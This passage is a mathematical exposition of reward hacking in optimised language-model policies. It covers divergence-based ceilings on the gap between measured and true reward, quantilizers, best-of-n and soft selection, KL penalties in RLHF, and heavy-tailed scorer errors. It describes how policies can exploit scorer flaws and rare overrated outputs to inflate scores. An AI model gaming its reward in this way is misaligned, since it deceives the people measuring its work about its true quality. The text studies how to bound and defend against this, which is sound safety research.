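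The scorer in the earlier example has an error of 10 on 1% of outputs. A policy that makes those outputs ten times as likely has an average error of 1.0. The density ratio is 10 for the flawed outputs and 0.909 for the others, so the chi-squared divergence is about 0.818 and the KL divergence about 0.144. If we set each limit just high enough to allow this policy, we can ask whether any other policy allowed under that limit could have a larger average error.

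The average error under the reference policy is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. The chi-squared formula gives $0.1+\sqrt{0.818\times0.99}=1.0$. With a density ratio of at most 10, the worst tenth of outputs contains the 1% with an error of 10 and another 9% with none, for an average of 1.0. The KL ceiling depends on the price:

| $\lambda$ | 2 | 4 | 4.17 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ceiling on the gap | 2.10 | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.03 | 1.62 |

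All three duals return 1.0, so no policy within any of the limits has a larger gap than this one.

A KL bound that uses only the range of the error is much looser. By Wahi's inequality, the gap can grow by at most $10\times\sqrt{0.144/2}=2.69$, which gives a ceiling of about 2.8 after adding the initial 0.1. The ceiling is this high because the inequality also has to cover a scorer with the same average error and range that overrates half the outputs by 5.1 and underrates the other half by 4.9. For that scorer, the worst gap within the KL limit is 2.72, close to the ceiling.

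The three exact ceilings agree only because the error takes just two values, so each limit fixes how common the flaw can become. Suppose the scorer also has an error of 100 on one output in 10,000. The average error barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.11, but the ceilings separate:

| Limit | One flaw | With the rarer flaw added |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Chi-squared at most 0.818 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
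| KL at most 0.144 | 1.0 | 3.18 |
| KL at most 0.144, using only the range | 2.79 | 27 |

In the third row, the worst policy makes the rarer flaw about 300 times as likely, which costs little in KL divergence.

Formulas that replace the whole error distribution with its variance may not give a ceiling unless the divergence limit is small. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) shows that as the limit shrinks towards zero, different divergences come to behave like multiples of chi-squared. For KL, this gives the approximation $\bar e+\sqrt{2K\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}$. With the single flaw, the approximation is 0.63, but the policy above has a gap of 1.0, so it isn't a ceiling at this distance. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022) proves that $\bar e+3\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}$ is a ceiling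 when $K$ is at most the variance divided by four times the square of the largest error. In the example, this allows a KL divergence of only 0.0025. If the condition is ignored, the formula still gives a valid ceiling of 1.23 with one flaw, but with the rarer flaw added it gives 1.72, which is below the true maximum of 3.18.

The chi-squared formula has no such condition, but its bound can be larger than any gap a policy can reach. In the single-flaw example, a policy that produces only flawed outputs has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a gap of 10, the largest possible. If the divergence limit is 200, the formula gives a bound of 14.2.

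Knowing the variance gives a much higher floor on the true reward for Wahi's scorer A, which overrates two rare outputs. After the limited push, the range alone gave a floor of 0.02. The error's variance under the reference policy is 0.0158, so the chi-squared formula limits the gap to 0.272. Subtracting this from the measured reward of 0.792 gives a floor of 0.520, and the true reward is 0.603. The gap can't quite reach the formula's limit here, because that would require some negative weights, but the exact maximum is only slightly lower, at 0.270.

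*Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) gives the KL and chi-squared duals and notes that standard sampling methods can solve both. For a reward scorer, though, measuring the error on each sampled output requires someone to establish its true reward. If they check 100 outputs from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that none contains the flaw that occurs in 1% of outputs, and the estimated upper limit would then be zero.

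### How far a method can travel

Wahi proposes a "reach" bound for comparing methods before running them. Let $D$ be the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that a method can produce with a given budget, and assume that a policy at KL divergence $d$ has a gap of at most $\varepsilon(d)$, where $\varepsilon$ is non-decreasing. Every policy the method can produce is within $D$ of the reference policy, so its gap is at most $\varepsilon(D)$. If we know how errors are distributed under the reference policy, the KL dual gives such an $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is an assumption that someone has to test.

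The reach is easier to find for some methods than for others. Picking the best-scoring of $n$ sampled answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. For prompt editing, a cap on the prompt's length leaves finitely many possible prompts but gives no useful limit on KL divergence, because adding a single line can greatly change behaviour.

Even a correct reach can give a loose ceiling. For the best of two answers, $D$ is at most 0.193, and the KL dual for the scorer with one flaw gives a ceiling of 1.2. But the gap never exceeds 0.2, because the method can return a flawed answer only if at least one of the two samples is flawed, which happens 1.99% of the time.

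Wahi also warns against ranking methods by their ceilings and gives a counterexample with three outputs. The reference policy produces each with probability 1/3, all are worthless, and the scorer wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. Methods A and B can each either leave the policy unchanged or make one change. A's change sets the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and B's sets them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

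| Method | Reach (KL) | Exact KL ceiling at that reach | Worst gap the method can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.280 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.013 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Method A moves much farther from the starting policy than method B does, but it shifts probability away from the flawed output, so its largest gap is the one it started with. Method B moves slightly towards the flawed output. A sharper inequality would not correct the ranking, because both ceilings are already exact for their distances. Some policy within a KL divergence of 0.280 gives the second output a probability of 0.70, and method A's ceiling has to cover that policy even though method A can't produce it.

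If one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst gap is at least as large. Training a network's weights might produce every policy that prompting can, but this would have to be shown for the particular model and training method. Even then, a search through the larger set of policies may miss an exploit that the narrower method finds quickly.

### Why the choice of variables matters

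For a chatbot that gives one answer, the gap is linear in the output probabilities. For an agent that acts over many steps, the gap is generally not linear in the action probabilities, because early actions determine which later choices the agent faces. Suppose an agent opens a file of answers with probability $p$ and, if it does, copies from it with probability $p$. Ignoring discounting, it copies the answers with probability $p^2$. At $p=0.5$, the gap is therefore a quarter of its maximum, whereas a linear gap would be half.

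*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which studies how one party should set rewards for another to optimise, deals with this by changing variables from the policy to the occupancy measure, in which the gap is linear. The possible occupancy measures $\mu$ are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations, one for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

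Here $p_0$ is the probability of starting in a state and $P$ the probability of moving from one state to another after an action. The equation means that the agent can be in a state only by starting there or arriving from somewhere else. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the solutions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners all come from deterministic policies. Finding the worst gap without a distance limit is then a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve reliably. KL and chi-squared limits on the occupancy measure are convex, so the problem stays convex when we add them, and a search can't get stuck at an exploit that is only locally the worst.

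Averaging the occupancy measures of the two agents above gives the occupancy measure of an agent that copies the answers half the time. To recover its policy, we divide the share of time for each action in a state by the total for that state, as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes. The resulting agent opens the file with probability 0.5 and, if it does, always copies.

Any feasible solution to the linear program's dual proves an upper limit on the gap. Such a solution assigns each state a number $V(s)$ that is at least as large as the error of any available action plus $\gamma$ times the average $V$ of the next state. No policy's gap can then exceed $(1-\gamma)$ times the average $V$ at the start. In the file example, suppose copying has an error of 10 and ends the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Setting $V$ to 10 once the file is open and to 9 at the start satisfies the condition,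 so the upper limit is $(1-0.9) \times 9 = 0.9$. An agent that always opens the file and copies from it has a gap of exactly 0.9.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this structure hidden convexity, because the same problem is generally not convex in the policy. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) points out that a learner controls the occupancy measure only indirectly, by changing its policy. A search over policies can therefore miss an exploit. For example, if an agent does not open the file and would not copy from it if it did, a small change to either behavior alone does not raise the score, so an algorithm that follows the slope of the score has no direction to follow.

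Network weights add another difficulty, because finding the worst gap need not be a convex problem in the weights. If it were, averaging the weights of two equally bad networks would always give a network at least as bad. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged. Averaging the weights from before and after the swap makes the two units identical and usually does change the behaviour, so the averaged network may be less bad.

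The ceilings still hold for neural networks, because every network's behaviour has some occupancy measure and the ceilings cover all occupancy measures. Perhaps no network can reach them, though. A language model has too many states for the certificate that needs one number per state, because every text it might have written so far is a separate state. The KL, chi-squared and density-ratio formulas avoid this problem because they need only the limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy and the distribution of the scorer's errors under the reference policy.

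## Limiting how much more likely any output can become

A cap on the density ratio is the easiest of the three limits to enforce, because some simple methods of choosing an output always satisfy it. These methods sample from the reference policy and use the measured reward only to decide which samples to keep.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by measured reward and draws one at random from the top share $q$ of the reference policy's probability. With $q=0.1$, it discards the lowest-scoring 90% of that probability and makes each remaining output ten times as likely. If the cut-off splits an output's probability, only the part above the cut-off is kept.

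Call this policy $\pi_q$, and let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]&=\sum_y\pi_q(y)\,c(y)\\&\le\sum_y\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q}\,c(y)\\&=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].\end{aligned}$$

This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. MIRI gives the example of a trading system whose designers forgot to mention market crashes. If a human trader's decisions cause \$1,000 of such damage on average, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that starts from the human's decisions causes at most \$10,000 on average, however it scores decisions.

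Among policies that satisfy this inequality for every non-negative cost, the quantilizer has the highest measured reward, though not necessarily the highest true reward. One non-negative cost is 1 on a single output and 0 on the rest, and for this cost the inequality prevents the output from becoming more than $1/q$ times as likely. Satisfying the inequality for every such cost is therefore the same as capping every density ratio at $1/q$. By the reasoning in the previous section, the policy with the highest measured reward under this cap is the one that raises the best-scoring outputs to the cap, which is the quantilizer.

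To get a floor under the true reward, take the cost to be the amount by which the scorer overrates an output, or zero if it doesn't. The reward gap is at most the average of this cost. Wahi's scorer A overrates two rare outputs, and the average overrating under the reference policy is 0.0227, so the gap is at most $0.0227/q$:

| $q$ | Measured reward | True reward | Proved floor |
|---|---|---|---|
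| 0.2 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.712 |
| 0.1 | 0.852 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
| 0.04 | 0.930 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.100 | below 0 |

The reference policy's true reward is 0.308, so the floor guarantees a large improvement at $q=0.2$. At $q=0.04$, only the two overrated outputs are left, and the true reward equals the floor. With scorer B, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ always returns the common but worthless output. The resulting gap is 0.9, the largest the bound allows.

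### When the scorer can also underrate

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the guarantee to scorers that err in both directions. Suppose that measured reward exceeds true reward by at most $k$ on average under the reference policy, and that the scorer never underrates an output by more than $b$. Then

$$J(\pi_q)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi_q)-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

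If there is no limit on underrating, a huge overrating of one output can cancel a huge underrating of another when errors are averaged. Any departure from the reference policy can then do unlimited harm, and only exact imitation has a guarantee. If we instead know the most the scorer can overrate any output, but not the most it can underrate one, either pure optimisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between does worse. Carey also points out that adding an imitation bonus to the reward does not provide the same protection, because the resulting policy may choose an action that never appears in the demonstrations.

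Carey compared quantilizers with an optimiser and with plain imitation on three simulated tasks, using demonstrations by human players. In one task, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, but its true reward was for staying upright and travelling far. The optimiser learned to lean forward and fall over. It did badly on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it each time. They clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, with $q=0.01$, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

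The guarantee doesn't explain this pattern. It applied only to a pinball game, where a player's score could be too high but never too low, and the quantilizers did not beat imitation there. Carey's quantilizers were also neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the proof, and their density ratios may have exceeded the cap.

### Choosing at random among good states

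Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a regret bound for an agent that picks a state instead of an output. The agent first visits every state, then chooses uniformly among those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays in the state it chose. Let $f$ be the largest share of states that may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can reach and remain in any state, and that good states are common, meaning that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the share of states with a reward below $\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

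At least a share $1-\delta$ of the states then passes the threshold, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most $f/(1-\delta)$. Otherwise it earns at least $\delta$ per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right).$$

This is largest at $\delta=1-\sqrt f$, where the regret per step is at most $1-(1-\sqrt f)^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and the regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same assumptions, the agents that try to infer and correct the corruption can have regret close to 1. The bound weakens to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

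Whether randomisation helps depends on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that randomises over actions will almost always end up in the corrupt state. If it randomises over the two states instead, it chooses the honest one half the time.

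Agents usually can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward, so Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that samples among whole policies. These policies must get their reward from different states, because otherwise the agent may just be choosing between many routes to the same corrupt state.

### Many steps multiply the factor

The cap applies only to what the rule ranks. An agent that ranks complete plans and draws from the top half ($q=0.5$) makes no plan more than twice as likely. If it instead ranks its options separately at each of ten steps and draws from the top half each time, a sequence of choices can become $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely.

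This worst case can occur. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two options, and the reference policy flips a fair coin for each. One combination of choices is harmful, and the reference policy produces it with probability 1 in 1,024. If the scorer rates the option in that combination higher at every step, an agent that keeps the higher-scoring half of its options each time always produces the harmful combination.

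A language model that writes 500 tokens makes 500 such choices. To keep the total factor at 10, it could use $q \approx 0.995$ at each step, which discards only about the worst 0.5% of the options. This is probably too little selection to be useful at most steps.

The factor doesn't have to multiply across steps if their costs add up. With ten independent choices, each with its own cost, $q=0.5$ at most doubles the expected cost of each choice, and so at most doubles the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises this case to agents whose actions affect later states, by treating the unknown cost as a penalty in the reward function. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the best policy for such an agent, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the assumption that costs add up excludes the harmful combination above, whose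 cost doesn't belong to any single step.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A guarantee of at most ten times the reference policy's expected cost is of little use if that cost is already high. MIRI suggests a reference policy that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. This also addresses the common objection that an agent with a modest goal might reach it by building an ambitious agent. If people rarely hand a decision to an unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer does so at most $1/q$ times as often as they do.

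MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of a trader's ordinary investments gain 100 and half lose 99. The trader makes a small profit on average, but the losses alone average 49.5 per investment. With $q=0.5$, the guarantee allows that average loss to double, so the quantilizer might lose 99 every time. The bound limits how much the losses can grow but does not preserve the gains that offset them.

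For a chatbot, the natural candidate is a language model trained only to predict human text, but such a model also imitates the harmful things people do. If one in a million of the programs it writes contains a deliberate back door, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could raise that rate to one in 10,000. A service that writes a million programs a day might then produce 100 back doors a day instead of one.

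### Best-of-n selection

The forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw $n$ outputs from the reference policy and return the one with the highest score. Developers already use this method, called best-of-$n$, to improve a finished model's answers.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can return an output $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ samples is $y$. This happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the density ratio never exceeds $n$. By the same argument as for the quantilizer, any non-negative expected cost grows by at most a factor of $n$.

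The KL limit quoted in the previous section follows from the ranks of the outputs. If no two outputs have the same score, an output that scores higher than a share $u$ of the reference policy's outputs has a density ratio of $n\,u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower. The average of $\log u$ for selected outputs is $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

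*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier work with proving that this is an upper limit in more general settings. A quantilizer with $q=1/n$ has the same cap on its density ratio as best-of-$n$, but its KL divergence is $\log n$ and it selects more strongly. With $n=10$, its average output is at the 95th percentile of scores, compared with the 91st for best-of-$n$.

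Suppose 1% of the reference policy's outputs have a flaw that always gets the highest score. Best-of-$n$ returns a flawed output whenever it samples at least one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$:

| $n$ | Chance of selecting the flaw | Bound from the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 100% |

The bound is nearly exact at $n=10$ but uninformative from $n=100$ on. If the flaw has an error of 10, as in the previous section, the reward gap at $n=10$ is 0.96, and the cap on the density ratio gives a ceiling of 1.0. A ceiling based on the chi-squared divergence of best-of-10 would be 2.2, and one based on its KL divergence would be 4.5. These are higher because they also cover policies that best-of-10 can't produce.

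Developers sometimes train a model to imitate its own selected answers, as Aminian and colleagues note Meta did with its language model Llama 2. If they repeat this, the caps from each round multiply, just as they do over many steps. Five rounds of best-of-4, imitated perfectly, could make an output 1,024 times as likely as it was originally.

### The winner's curse

The flaw is an extreme case of a problem that affects any noisy scorer. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders all estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it, so the winner overpays. Likewise, the highest-scoring answer has probably been scored too high, even if the scorer's errors average zero over all answers.

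Suppose every answer is equally good and the scorer adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is overrated by 1.54 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 by 2.51. If the answers' true quality also varies, with the same spread and independently of the error, half of the winner's expected lead over the average answer comes from higher true quality. As the number of answers grows, the winner is still overrated by more, but its true quality also rises.

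The true reward can fall only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them. Khalaf and colleagues created this by making the scores wrong only at the top of the range. As $n$ grew, the true reward rose and then fell, while the score kept rising.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-$n$, which Verdun, Khalaf's co-author, and other researchers proposed in 2025, also draws $n$ outputs but then chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\lambda\hat R)$. At $\lambda=0$ the score has no effect, and for very large $\lambda$ the method becomes ordinary best-of-$n$. If scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no sample's weight can be more than $e^{\lambda R_{\max}}$ times another's. The density ratio is therefore at most

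$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\lambda R_{\max}}}\;<\;e^{\lambda R_{\max}}\qquad(\lambda>0).$$

Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. For $\lambda R_{\max}=2$, the cap on the density ratio is 4.5 at $n=10$ and 6.9 at $n=100$, and it never reaches 7.4. Suppose outputs with a certain flaw make up 1% of the base model's samples and get the maximum score, while all other outputs get 0. As $n$ grows, the chance of selecting a flawed output levels off at about 7%, whereas with ordinary best-of-$n$ it approaches 100%.

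However, the cap applies equally to good outputs. Suppose the 1% are the only correct solutions to a hard problem and the scorer ranks them above all other outputs. Best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, but soft selection with this $\lambda$ does so at most 7% of the time.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret against the best possible policy. For ordinary best-of-$n$, their bound depends on the scorer's largest error on any output. For soft selection, it depends on an average that gives extra weight to large errors, plus a penalty of $\log C/\lambda$, where $1/C$ is the probability that the reference policy produces one of the truly best outputs. The formula shows why an intermediate $\lambda$ may be best, but the bound can be too loose to be a useful guarantee. If rewards range from 0 to 1, $C=100$ and $\lambda=2$, the penalty alone is 2.3, which is more than the largest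 possible regret of 1.

Tests of the method used a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another model as a judge in place of the true reward. With a weak reward model, the quality of the selected answers fell at large $n$, and soft selection reduced the decline.

*Privacy Without Regret* adds random noise to each score before picking the highest, to hide how much any one person's preferences influenced the scorer. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution of scale $\sigma$, each sample's chance of being picked is exactly its chance under soft best-of-$n$ with $\lambda=1/\sigma$, so the same cap on the density ratio applies.

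The paper shows that this noise limits the winner's curse when the scorer's errors are normally distributed. In the example with equally good answers, noise with $\sigma=1$ keeps the average overrating below 1.0 for any $n$, while without noise it grows without limit. With the noise, the selected answer outscores a fresh sample at most 76% of the time, compared with $n/(n+1)$ for best-of-$n$ without it. The noise doesn't reduce answer quality here because the answers are equally good, but with a partly accurate scorer it would also hide real differences.

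The regret bound in *Privacy Without Regret* includes a loss proportional to $\sigma C$, which grows as noise is added, and another proportional to $\varepsilon^2/\sigma$, which shrinks. Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the scorer under the reference policy. Setting $\sigma=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ balances the two losses, and the paper then bounds regret by $3\varepsilon\sqrt C$ for large $n$. No method that only samples from the reference policy and sees the samples' probabilities and scores can guarantee regret below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$. With the paper's example values of $\varepsilon=0.35$ and $C=2$, the upper limit is 1.48 and the lower limit is 0.12. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the upper limit guarantees nothing, because regret cannot exceed 1.

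The number of samples the proof needs also grows exponentially as the noise shrinks. When rewards range up to 5 and $\sigma=1$, the paper estimates that the bound starts improving at its long-run rate only after about 10,000 samples. A second method avoids this by accepting a sample with a probability that rises linearly once its noisy score passes a threshold. In experiments on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with two language models and four reward models, ordinary best-of-$n$ got worse beyond some number of samples, but neither noisy method did. At equal levels of privacy, the second method did at least as well as the first.

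### Choosing the strength from checked outputs

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, measures the true reward on a sample of outputs to find the point at which stronger selection stops raising it. For soft selection, this is where the covariance between true reward and score percentile among the selected outputs is zero. At a lower $\lambda$, outputs with higher scores are still better on average. The algorithm can also tune $n$, or the average number of samples in best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws $1+N$ outputs, where $N$ follows a Poisson distribution. The density ratio in that variant can't exceed the average number of samples.

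The search relies on a theorem that expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. For best-of-$n$, this holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose true reward is 0 for the lower half of scores, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 up to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Under best-of-$n$, the expected true reward is 0.61 at $n=3$, 0.05 at $n=45$ and 0.63 at $n=1{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. In such cases, the algorithm might stop at a low point or a minor peak.

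The result estimates the best setting but doesn't guarantee it, because nothing limits the loss if the checked outputs are unrepresentative. The caps on the density ratio still hold at the chosen setting.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with a tuned $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for the true reward, in some cases after corrupting 25% of the preference labels. Tuning $\lambda$ kept the true reward near its peak when best-of-$n$ would have gone past that peak. When a small model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the score.

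## KL penalties and the tails of the error

Best-of-$n$ can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely, but training a model's weights on a reward has no such built-in cap. Developers who train language models against a reward model therefore often charge for distance, and look for the policy that maximises

$$\hat J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty subtracts $\beta$ points of reward for each nat of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when logarithms are natural). As with the KL dual, the best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential, here $\exp(\hat R/\beta)$, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

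*Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book describes how the use of KL penalties has changed. The first developers to train language models with RLHF chose a target KL, and a controller raised $\beta$ when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. Current recipes use a small fixed $\beta$, such as 0.05, and many that train on verifiers have no KL term.

A small penalty weight $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference policy. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at $\beta=0.05$ has a KL divergence of 200 and an average score 20 standard deviations above the reference average. Training would presumably stop well before that. The guarantees below depend on the KL divergence, not the penalty, so they also apply to a model trained without a penalty, provided someone measures its KL divergence from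 the reference policy.

### A limit that grows with the square root of KL

Let $X$ be any number attached to an output, with average $\bar X$ under the reference policy. $X$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if, for every number $t$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[e^{t(X-\bar X)}\bigr]\le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this condition with equality, so the condition roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under that normal distribution. Any random variable confined to an interval of width $M$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=M/2$.

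Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this condition to limit how far the average of $X$ can move. Take the KL dual with a price of $1/t$. For any policy within a KL divergence of $K$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\bar X\;\le\;\frac Kt+\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[e^{t(X-\bar X)}\bigr]\;\le\;\frac Kt+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives

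$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\bar X\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The same argument applied to $-X$ shows that the average can't fall by more than this either. If $X$ lies in an interval of width $M$, the limit is $M\sqrt{K/2}$, which is Wahi's bound.

Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.62, so the limit on its gain is $2.69\sigma$. With normally distributed scores, its actual gain is about $2.51\sigma$. The exponential weights of the KL-penalised optimum would reach $2.69\sigma$, the most any algorithm can gain at the same divergence.

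The guarantee depends on the choice of $X$. Mroueh mostly takes it to be the measured reward, and the inequality then limits the score, which doesn't help if the whole increase is error. To limit the reward gap, $X$ has to be the error. Suppose the measured reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter 0.5. Best-of-100 raises the score by 2.51 and the gap by at most 1.35, so the true reward rises by at least 1.16. If the error is normal and independent of the true reward, the actual rise is 1.88, but the lower bound of 1.16 holds however the error and the true reward are related.

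Mroueh also considers a scorer whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every output. The gains in measured and true reward can then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the optimized and original policies, which is 0.945 for best-of-100. This assumption is strong because it covers outputs that nobody has ever seen.

The limit is weaker when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. For sub-gamma distributions, Mroueh's bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}+cK$, where $c$ describes the tail. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, both $\sigma$ and $c$ are 1. The bound at the divergence of best-of-100 is then 6.3, and the largest rise any policy can achieve is about 5.5, twice as much as with normal errors. When scores have this tail, the penalized objective has no optimum if $\beta$ is at or below 1, because each further nat of KL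 can raise the score by more than it raises the penalty.

### Unlimited score at almost no distance

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with still heavier tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. The average of $\exp(e/\lambda)$ is then infinite for every $\lambda > 0$, so the KL dual gives an infinite upper bound. Kwa and colleagues prove that no finite bound holds, because for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy within that divergence exceeds the target.

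Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. The reference policy then produces an error above a million once in a trillion outputs. A new policy can move 0.1% of its probability onto those outputs and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least $0.001\times1{,}000{,}000=1{,}000$ to the average score, and the KL divergence is about

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\log 0.999\;\approx\;0.02.$$

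Going further out into the tail makes the same gain cheaper:

| Errors above | Reference probability | New probability | KL | Added score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.020 | at least 1,000 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.00024 | at least 1,000 |
| $10^{10}$ | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 0.0000029 | at least 1,000 |

With a normal error of standard deviation 1, adding 1,000 would take a KL divergence of 500,000.

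If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can change its mean by at most 0.2 in either direction. The gap between the learned and true rewards can still grow without limit, but the true reward stays close to where it started, so the loss is the improvement that training was supposed to bring. This no longer holds if true harm can be extreme as well. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum version of Kwa and colleagues' argument, one of its authors points out that KL then restricts neither the gap nor the true reward, which could even go to minus infinity.

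The proof carries over to language models by reweighting whole texts and then deriving the next-token probabilities that produce those weights. Measuring KL between occupancy measures, as one might for an agent, doesn't fix the problem, because the weakness is in KL itself.

A policy like this matches the reference policy on 999 outputs out of 1,000, so it would be hard to recognise from its behaviour. A commenter on the post objected that rewards this large would be easy to spot as outliers during training. The author conceded that detection was possible, though difficult, but worried about future training methods in which people can't inspect the rewards.

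Training may also never find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think a penalised run is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL. Once the average score is very large, the best way to raise it further within the cap is to give up ordinary quality and make the rare exploits more extreme.

They find the same split between light and heavy tails without any KL term, by keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. Suppose true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the error is independent of it, and only the top 1 in 10,000 outputs are kept. If the error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average true reward of those outputs is 2.8. With the $1/t^2$ error, it is 0.02, because almost all of them pass the threshold through error alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application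 to value alignment* (2024), that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

### Capping the ratio or clipping the reward

One of the two fixes the forum post suggests is to cap the density ratio, as quantilizers do. The policy in the first row of the table makes some outputs a billion times as likely. With a cap of 10, the gap in that example could be at most 6.3, the average error over the worst tenth of outputs. If the tail falls a little faster, as $1/t^3$, the variance is finite, so a chi-squared limit is enough to bound the gap, but a KL limit still is not.

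The other remedy is to force every reward into a fixed interval. Bounded quantities can't be heavy-tailed, so the square-root limit applies again. But if developers bound the average score instead of each output's score, a policy can still raise the average with a few enormous errors, and the objective gives it no incentive to do anything else.

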